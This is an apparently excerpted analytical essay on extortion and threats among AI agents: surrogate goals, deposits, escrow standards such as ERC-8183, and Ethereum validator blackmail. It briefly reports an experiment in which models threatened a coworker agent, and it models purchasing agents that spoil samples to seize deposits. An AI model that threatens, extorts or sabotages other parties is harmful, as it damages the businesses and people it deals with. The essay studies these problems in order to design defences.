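Making conflict less damaging is not by itself a safe improvement, because people may then take more risks. In the game of Chicken described earlier, drivers who can't coordinate crash in 1% of games. If padding on the cars reduced each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 5, each would go straight one time in five, and they would crash in 4% of games. Each driver's average loss would double, from 0.1 to 0.2. They would gain from the padding only if they kept driving as though the loss were still 10. This is why Bob's agent has to take the burning of money as seriously as the advertisements.

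The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the simulated war mentioned earlier as another example, provided that both sides make the same demands they would make if the war were real. More generally, two agents can commit to a fallback that applies only if their original demands are incompatible. Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues designed a fallback that leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded.

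In the earlier example, two AI systems must divide 100 hours of computing time. The first demands 62.5 hours and the second demands 50. If the first conceded, it would get 50 hours, and if the second conceded, it would get 37.5. The fallback guarantees them at least these amounts, so only 12.5 hours remain in dispute. The fallback doesn't reward either system for refusing to concede, since each could have got its guaranteed amount by conceding.

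*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a more general method called a token game. The players first commit to taking particular real actions for each combination of messages they might send. They then exchange messages, which have no effect by themselves. If this new game has the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs, the players can expect to play it in the same way and get a better outcome. They don't have to agree on how the original game would have gone.

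Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider what players could achieve if they could destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with outsiders. Destroying payoffs can help by keeping the new game's payoffs in proportion to the old ones, so that no player has a reason to play differently.

### Why agents might not agree to them

Two sides may reject an arrangement that would make both better off. Alice might fear that Bob will bargain harder once a surrogate goal protects him. If he expects no harm from refusing, he could order his agent to give in only 20% of the time, which would cut Alice's average gain from $260 to $20. A threatener that foresees this may ignore surrogate goals to discourage people like Bob from relying on them.

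It may therefore matter whether Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal before or after the policy for responding to threats is set. If the agent already has the goal and Bob lets it choose the policy, it will treat burned money as a real loss when it decides. But if Bob sets the policy himself, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect him, he has a strong incentive to refuse to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

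Researchers haven't settled what promise would reassure the other side. Bob could promise to demand the same amount whether or not Alice takes part in the arrangement. But suppose he demands 60% of a disputed sum in both cases, and would have demanded only 50% had he known from the start that she would refuse. He has kept his promise, but expecting protection has still made him greedier. The agenda leaves open whether an agent must rule this out too.

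Two agents might also prefer different improvements. One might propose a simulated war and the other a surrogate goal, or each might insist on the fallback that suits it best. They would then have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents avoid this, but their results assume that agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. The results also assume that agents who refuse to take part won't punish those who do.

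Even if a surrogate goal improves on Bob's usual policy, he might do better still with a different policy altogether, such as refusing all threats.

Some people take this objection further and argue that ideally rational agents would never give in, so nobody would bother to threaten them. Readers of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* doubted this. One described a game in which two players divide $10, and one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. An agent that wants as much as it can get takes the remaining $1, so the rock gets $9. Another reader replied that if the agent accepts the $1 slightly less than five times in nine, the rock averages less than $5, which is worse than an equal split. But a rock can't learn from this, so the two will fail to reach a deal more than four times in nine.

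Even a good policy for resisting threats can sometimes fail, and a surrogate goal can make those failures less harmful. If Bob's agent never gives in to real threats, it should never give in to threats of burning money either, so Bob loses nothing by adding the goal. This defence works only if threateners target the surrogate, and one that doesn't adjust to Bob's new goal may keep threatening the advertisements.

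The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks early mistakes could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal when one would be most useful. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible. It also plans to check, possibly with Payne's nuclear simulation, whether current models recommend irreversible commitments too readily.

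### Losses that surrogate goals don't prevent

Bob still loses $300 on average in the example, because his agent still leaves the market 60% of the time. A surrogate goal makes refusal harmless to the principal, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to refuse. The very cautious system described earlier would pay as much to prevent a surrogate threat as to prevent a real one, and its payments could still attract other threateners.

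In a hold-up, the customer who offers $1,000 for the adapted unit threatens only to walk away, not to spend money on hurting the supplier. A surrogate goal has no harmful act to replace, because the supplier's loss would come from the missed sale.

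## Designing stakes for deployments of several AI agents

A surrogate goal can't stop hold-up, so firms whose agents trade with each other have to deal with it in the terms of the trade. Those terms also have to discourage cheating without inviting extortion. Suppose a hospital pump maker's purchasing agent orders 2,000 plastic housings for $40,000 from another firm's supplier agent. The supplier must first spend $6,000 on a mould that fits only this pump. Making the housings properly then costs $28,000, leaving the supplier a profit of $6,000.

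The supplier could save $8,000 by using a cheaper plastic, but that plastic cracks after a few months and would cost the pump maker $15,000 in repairs. A laboratory tests a sample from each batch, but the two plastics are hard to tell apart, so the laboratory fails only 85% of bad batches and also fails 5% of good ones. The pump maker pays on delivery, and the supplier posts a deposit that it loses if the batch fails the test. These figures are illustrative.

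### How large the deposit should be

A supplier that cheats saves $8,000 but raises its chance of losing the deposit from 5% to 85%. This 80-point increase outweighs the saving only if the deposit is above $10,000. In general, the deposit must exceed g / (q − e) to deter cheating, where g is the gain from cheating, q is the chance that a bad batch fails and e is the chance that a good one fails.

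The purchasing agent can cheat too. If the pump maker receives the deposit when a batch fails, its agent could have the sample left in a hot warehouse before the test, which raises a good batch's chance of failing from 5% to 45%. Suppose this contrived breach costs the pump maker $6,000 on average, counting the risk of getting caught and of losing a good supplier. The higher chance of failure gains the pump maker 40% of the deposit on average, so cheating is profitable once the deposit is above $15,000. In general, cheating is profitable when the deposit is above c / (s(x − e)), where c is the average cost of spoiling the sample, s is the share of the deposit that the pump maker gains, x is the chance that a good batch fails after its sample is spoiled, and e is the chance that it fails otherwise.

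| Deposit | Supplier's average gain from cheating | Pump maker's average gain from contrived breach | Honest supplier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4,000 | −$4,000 | $250 |
| $12,000 | −$1,600 | −$1,200 | $600 |
| $20,000 | −$8,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A $12,000 deposit deters both sides, but wrongful forfeits cost an honest supplier a tenth of its profit. They would use up the whole profit if the deposit were $120,000, so in this deal the risk of contrived breach limits the deposit more tightly.

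If cheating saved the supplier more than $12,000, no deposit would work, because deterring the supplier would take more than $15,000. The firms could then split the order into batches. With four batches of 500 housings, the supplier would save $2,000 by cheating on a batch, compared with $8,000 on the original order. A $3,000 deposit would then be enough, as long as the supplier replaced it after any loss. The pump maker would gain only $1,200 on average by spoiling a sample, and would still risk its relationship with the supplier. However, the firms would have to pay for four deliveries and four tests.

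### Who holds the deposit

If the pump maker holds the deposit itself, it can keep the money without a failed test. Suppose keeping it wrongly would cost the pump maker $6,000 in lost business and legal risk. Any deposit above $6,000 is then worth stealing, but a deposit below $10,000 doesn't deter the supplier, so no amount both deters the supplier and is safe with the pump maker.

An escrow service avoids this problem for a fee, and a smart contract can do the same job with code, but somebody may still control that code. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft standard for escrow between AI agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain. An administrator can replace the contract's code in the example program published with the draft, so anyone who stole the administrator's key could take the money held in the contract.

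The pump maker could also pay $28,000 on delivery and put the other $12,000 in escrow until the test. This gives both sides the same incentives as a deposit. The supplier needs no spare cash to take part, but it has to wait longer for its money.

### Who judges the quality

A more accurate judge reduces both the deposit and the harm to honest suppliers. Asking several judges is one way to improve accuracy. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer described a test in which three AI models checked a piece of work. Two approved it, one objected that the evidence was insufficient, and the system rejected the work.

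Such a strict rule catches more cheats but punishes more honest suppliers. Suppose three judges are each as accurate as the laboratory and make unrelated mistakes.

| Rule | Bad batches that fail | Good batches that fail | Smallest effective deposit | Honest supplier's average loss at that deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 85% | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| Two of three must approve | 94% | 0.7% | About $8,600 | About $60 |
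| All three must approve | 99.7% | 14% | About $9,400 | About $1,340 |

A majority vote is much better for honest suppliers here. But AI models often make the same mistakes, so using three of them probably helps less than the table suggests.

The judge's pay can also bias its decisions. In the example program for ERC-8183, the judge, called an evaluator, can earn a percentage of the price for approving work but earns nothing for rejecting it. With a fee of 1%, it would earn $400 by passing a bad batch of housings. A judge that received forfeited deposits would instead have a reason to reject good work. A flat fee for either decision avoids both biases, though a firm could still bribe the judge.

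Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed that evaluators post their own stakes and that the system choose evaluators partly at random, so that a client can't pick a friendly one. The stake has to be larger than the bribe because some corrupt rulings will go undetected. If a second check exposes half of them, an evaluator needs a stake of more than $24,000 to resist a $12,000 bribe. Someone must also judge the evaluator, and that person could extort the evaluator in turn.

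### Where the forfeited money goes

The purchasing agent might threaten to spoil the sample unless the supplier refunds $2,000. With a $12,000 deposit, a spoiled sample would cost the supplier $4,800 on average, so it should pay the refund if it thinks the threat is more than 42% likely to be real. Carrying out the threat costs the pump maker $6,000, but it gets $4,800 back on average if the deposit goes to it.

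| Who receives the deposit | Contrived breach pays above | Pump maker's average compensation for a bad batch | The $2,000 threat pays if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump maker | $15,000 | $10,200 | 38% |
| Half to the pump maker, half to a charity | $30,000 | $5,100 | 64% |
| A charity, or nobody | No limit | 0 | 75% |

Sending the money elsewhere means the pump maker can't profit from contriving a breach, and it makes the threat riskier. But the pump maker then has to bear the whole cost of a bad batch. That may make it reluctant to order at all, since Raub found that people trust much more when a forfeited hostage compensates them. Splitting the money is a reasonable compromise when the pump maker's honesty is in doubt.

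Destroying the deposit also wastes the money. If the pump maker receives wrongful forfeits, it gains the $600 per order that the honest supplier loses on average, and it can pay the supplier a higher price to compensate. If nobody receives them, the two firms together lose an average of $600 per order. The forfeits can instead go to a charity that neither firm controls, so that the money is still used.

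### What an agent may pay without approval

A spending limit protects the supplier's agent even if it gives in too easily. If the agent can refund only $500 without a manager's approval, the threat in the first row is worth making only if the chance of payment is above 71%. There should also be a monthly limit, or the purchasing agent could make the same demand ten times.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe oversight layers, which monitor an agent and let a person or another system reject its actions. The paper warns that people may ignore alerts that come too often. A low limit on what an agent can pay without a manager's approval also delays honest settlements, such as a $1,500 refund for a box damaged in transit. And if someone threatens the agent to get a larger payment, the limit only passes the threat on to the manager, who may decide to pay.

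The purchasing agent also needs a limit, and should authorise the contract to withdraw exactly $40,000 for this order, not the company's whole balance. ERC-8183 requires a client to state the price it expects when it pays, so that the supplier can't raise the price at the last moment. The example program leaves out this check and lets the supplier change the price until the client pays, so a supplier could raise the price and take up to the full amount the agent had authorised.

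### Protecting the supplier's preparation

Once the supplier has paid for the mould, the purchasing agent can demand a discount. The supplier would rather accept any price above $28,000 than lose the order, so the discount could cost it up to $12,000. The supplier's own deposit doesn't prevent this.

The pump maker could put $6,000 in escrow, to be paid to the supplier if the pump maker cancels. The supplier would then refuse any price below $34,000, so it could lose its profit but not the cost of the mould. A cancellation payment of $12,000 would protect the profit too, but the supplier would do as well from a cancelled order as from a finished one, which is the hazard Williamson saw in a full cash hostage. A supplier might also claim the payment without making the mould, so the escrow service should ask for proof that the mould exists. The pump maker could avoid much of this trouble by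 buying the mould itself and lending it to the supplier.

A second deposit, posted by the pump maker, could discourage it from spoiling samples. If it would lose $10,000 for tampering and the laboratory would notice 30% of the time, tampering would cost it another $3,000 on average. Contrived breach would then pay only when the supplier's deposit is above $22,500, so that deposit could be set higher to deter the supplier when it has more to gain from cheating. But laboratories also make mistakes about tampering, and a pump maker that fears a false accusation may not complain about a bad batch.

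The two firms don't need equal deposits. Each deposit has to match what its owner could gain by cheating.

### What agents can use in 2026

Agents can already pay each other, publish an identity and put a payment in escrow, but the common standards don't require a supplier to post a deposit.

| System | Status in 2026 | What someone can lose |
|---|---|---|
| x402, automatic payments over the web | In use since May 2025 | Nothing beyond the payment |
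| ERC-8004, registries of agents | In use on Ethereum since January | Reputation |
| ERC-8183, escrow for jobs | Draft, in use on some networks | The client's payment |
| Deposits for ERC-8183 evaluators | Proposed | The evaluator's deposit |
| Caps on penalties, based on audits | Proposed | Penalties up to the cap |

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number linked to its published card and blockchain address. The reputation registry records which customers may leave feedback on which agents. The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, each scored from 0 to 100. *ERC-8004* leaves any slashing, the automatic forfeiture of a deposit for breaking a rule, to separate systems.

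In the original proposal, an agent authorises a customer to leave feedback when it accepts a job. Strangers therefore can't extort the supplier by threatening a false review, but the pump maker can, because it is a customer. Nobody can delete the blockchain entry that authorised the review. In the version that Gatta and colleagues describe, each identity is a type of token that owners can normally sell, so a dishonest firm might buy an identity with a good record instead of earning one.

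RNWY, a company that publishes trust scores for agents, reports that ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum's main network on January 29, 2026, and that more than 150,000 agents have registered. That total can include agents that have never done any business, so it shows little about trade. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that BNB Chain launched the first working version of ERC-8183 before the standard was final, and that Virtuals Protocol began offering it on another network, Arbitrum, in March.

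Under ERC-8183, the client puts the whole price in escrow, the supplier submits its work, and the evaluator either releases the payment or refunds it. For the pump housings, this would deter the supplier from cheating several times over, because a cheating supplier would lose $32,000 more on average than an honest one. But if the pump maker, as the client, could keep the housings after a failed test, it would gain $10,000 on average by spoiling the sample. A supplier can ask for physical goods back, but a client that has received a report or software can keep a copy.

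Other rules in the draft also favor the client:

- The client can act as the evaluator. It can then cancel for a full refund after the supplier has paid for a mould.
- If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client gets its money back, even if the supplier has delivered.
- The client can attach extra code to the job, and faulty or malicious code can block approval until the deadline. The example program accepts only code that an administrator has approved, which reduces this danger.
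- Nobody can appeal. If an appeal reversed half of all wrongful forfeits, it would save an honest supplier with a $12,000 deposit about $300 per order.

Crapis and colleagues suggest using reputation or staking to keep evaluators honest on valuable jobs. One developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion had put an evaluator on a test network but did not require a stake. CryptoSlate listed several ways to back evaluators' judgments and found that none was yet a settled standard.

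A supplier could also post a compute bond, a deposit of prepaid computing time. This might restrain an AI system that cares more about computing power than about its owner's money. If the pump maker could use or sell the forfeited hours, it would have the same reason to contrive a breach as with a cash deposit. The bond would work like a destroyed deposit if the cloud provider cancelled the hours instead.

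### How slashing can become a lever

Ethereum already uses slashing on a large scale. The computers that check its transactions, called validators, each need a deposit of at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and lose part of it if they sign contradictory statements. Each validator has a withdrawal key, which the owner can keep offline, and a signing key, which must stay online because the validator uses it constantly.

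Someone who steals only an Ethereum validator's signing key can't take the deposit, but can destroy part of it by signing contradictory statements. Liochon explained in *Trustless validator blackmailing with the blockchain* how a thief could profit from this. In a large attack, each victim might lose all 32 ETH, while the thief would earn only about 0.05 ETH for reporting the offence. The thief would do better to demand 16 ETH for not signing the statements. A thief could also threaten owners whose keys it didn't have, because they might be unable to tell whether it had them.

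A reader objected that the victim should refuse to pay, because the thief would still have the key afterwards and could demand more. Liochon replied by proposing a smart contract that holds the ransom, returns it if the validator is slashed, and pays the thief only once the validator has safely left the network or a year has passed. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar contract in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* and found that a rational victim would pay. Escrow can therefore make an extorter's promise as believable as a supplier's.

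The thief may have less reason to carry out the threat than Bhudia and colleagues argued. They expected the reward for reporting an offence to motivate it, but Bhudia, O’Keeffe and Hurley-Smith (2024) explain in *Revoke* that Ethereum pays this reward to whichever validator adds the evidence to the blockchain. Unless the thief also controls that validator, it gains only a reputation for slashing victims who refuse.

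### Has anyone done it?

The research describes a possible attack, which Bhudia and colleagues still presented in 2024 as something criminals might do in the future. None of the known incidents involved a ransom.

A security failure at InfStones, a company that runs validators, shows how the opportunity could arise. InfStones ran 10,001 validators for Lido, a service that pools people's ETH. *Lido on Ethereum Node Operator (InfStones) Platform Vulnerability Investigation* (Izzy, 2023) reported that outsiders might have been able to take control of 25 InfStones servers. The company said no Lido keys had leaked, while the researchers who found the flaw said attackers could have extracted the keys of all its validators. Nobody showed that a theft had occurred, but InfStones withdrew all 10,001 validators as a precaution.

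Honest operators sometimes get slashed by accident. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that 39 validators lost money after mistakes by the companies running them. Routine maintenance caused one group of penalties, and investigators blamed another on a second copy of a validator that signed the same things as the first. AI agents could have similar accidents. A backup protects the supplier's agent from threats of deletion, but if it starts running alongside the original, the two might promise the same housings to different customers and forfeit a deposit.

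An operator could also use the signing key against its own client. Many owners hire an operator to run their validator, and until recently only the signing key could start a withdrawal. One proposal, reproduced by EIPs Fun, warned that the operator could hold the owner's ETH "hostage". *EIP-7002* (Ryan, Kalinin and colleagues, 2023) proposed letting the owner start a withdrawal without the signing key, and a later proposal, reproduced by XIP Hub, confirms that Ethereum has added such requests. The operator can no longer refuse a withdrawal, but it can still cause slashing, because a validator can lose money while it is leaving.

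### Smaller penalties and separate keys

In 2023, Bhudia and colleagues discussed a smaller fixed penalty as a possible defence, since an extorter can demand only what the victim would otherwise lose. They warned that it might also weaken the blockchain's security, and left open whether Ethereum could safely adopt it. Ethereum has since reduced the penalty for another reason. Figment's *EIP-7521* explains that the proposed cut, from 1/32 of the deposit to 1/4096, was meant to avoid discouraging validators with larger deposits. For a 32 ETH deposit, the penalty fell from 1 ETH, the figure given in Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*, to about 0.008 ETH.

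Slashed validators pay a second penalty that grows with the number slashed at around the same time. Each loses a fraction of its deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits that belongs to recently slashed validators, up to the whole deposit.

| Validators the thief controls | Total penalties under the old rule | Total penalties under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 ETH | About 0.008 ETH |
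| 10,000 | About 20,700 ETH | About 10,700 ETH |

These totals leave out smaller penalties and lost earnings. The change removes nearly all of what a thief could threaten with one validator, but only about half of what a thief could threaten with 10,000. This suits Ethereum, because one dishonest validator does little damage, while thousands acting together could do a lot. It also means large operators remain the best targets.

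The supplier's agent could become a large target in the same way. If it has posted a $12,000 deposit with each of 50 customers, anyone who hijacks it can threaten to ruin every order and destroy the $600,000 in deposits. Bhudia and colleagues advise operators to divide their validators so that one break-in can't reach them all. If the supplier used ten agents with separate passwords and five customers each, one break-in would put only $60,000 at risk.

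A cap on total deposits would have a similar effect. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting the total penalties an agent can face according to how well it performs in audits. With a cap of $100,000, the supplier's agent could have no more than eight $12,000 deposits at once. But the proposal would allow only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which rules out many disputes about quality.

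If deposits were returned whenever a hijacked agent caused the breach, every cheat would claim that its agent had been hijacked. Bhudia and colleagues point out the same problem for validators. Their *Revoke* proposal would instead let an owner replace a stolen signing key. The validator would stop working and pay small penalties during the change, but once the change was final, offences signed with the old key would no longer count against it. The supplier could arrange a similar option, such as suspending its agent and its open orders for a small fee.

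### Alternatives to deposits

If one company owned both the pump factory and the housing factory, it wouldn't save $8,000 on plastic if that meant spending $15,000 on repairs. It would need no deposit, and it couldn't gain from a hold-up over the mould. But it would lose the benefit of choosing among competing suppliers, and it would have to instruct both agents to consider the whole company's profit. Common ownership also doesn't guarantee good behavior between agents. In the experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, several models threatened an agent that was supposed to be their coworker.

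Insurance can remove a deposit's deterrent effect. If the supplier's insurer pays 80% of any forfeit, the supplier loses only $2,400 of its $12,000, and cheating becomes profitable again. Restoring the deterrent would take a deposit of more than $50,000, which would give the pump maker a strong temptation to contrive a breach if it received the money. It is better for the pump maker to insure itself against bad batches. It then has less need for the forfeited money, which can go to a charity instead, though the insurer has to watch for false claims.

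Legal liability can replace much of a deposit without tying up money. Suppose the pump maker wins its $15,000 in court after half of all bad batches, and courts never penalise an honest supplier. Cheating then costs the supplier $7,500 on average, which reduces the temptation to $500. A deposit of just over $625 is enough to remove the rest. Liability fails if the supplier is a shell company with no assets, or if a lawsuit costs more than the pump maker could recover. Deposits are most useful for new and distant suppliers.

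The pump maker also has to know whom to sue. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legal identity, which could stay private unless a court or another authorised party needed it. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which agents post stakes, but every agent also has an identifiable human owner and people settle disputes. Honest customers benefit from knowing who owns an agent, but an extorter can use the same information to send the owner a demand.

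In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents that learn by trial and error agree to binding payments that depended on what happened in a game. They proved that if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest total payoff. Yao and colleagues later found that language models invested reliably under a contract that nobody could renegotiate, and not at all under one that the buyer could ignore.

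If everyone could see which plastic the supplier had used, a penalty of just over $8,000 would be enough, and an honest supplier would never pay it. Chan and colleagues note that smart contracts can't handle agreements about physical conditions without a reliable source of information. The laboratory is that source for the pump housings, and because it makes mistakes, an honest supplier with a $12,000 deposit loses $600 per order.
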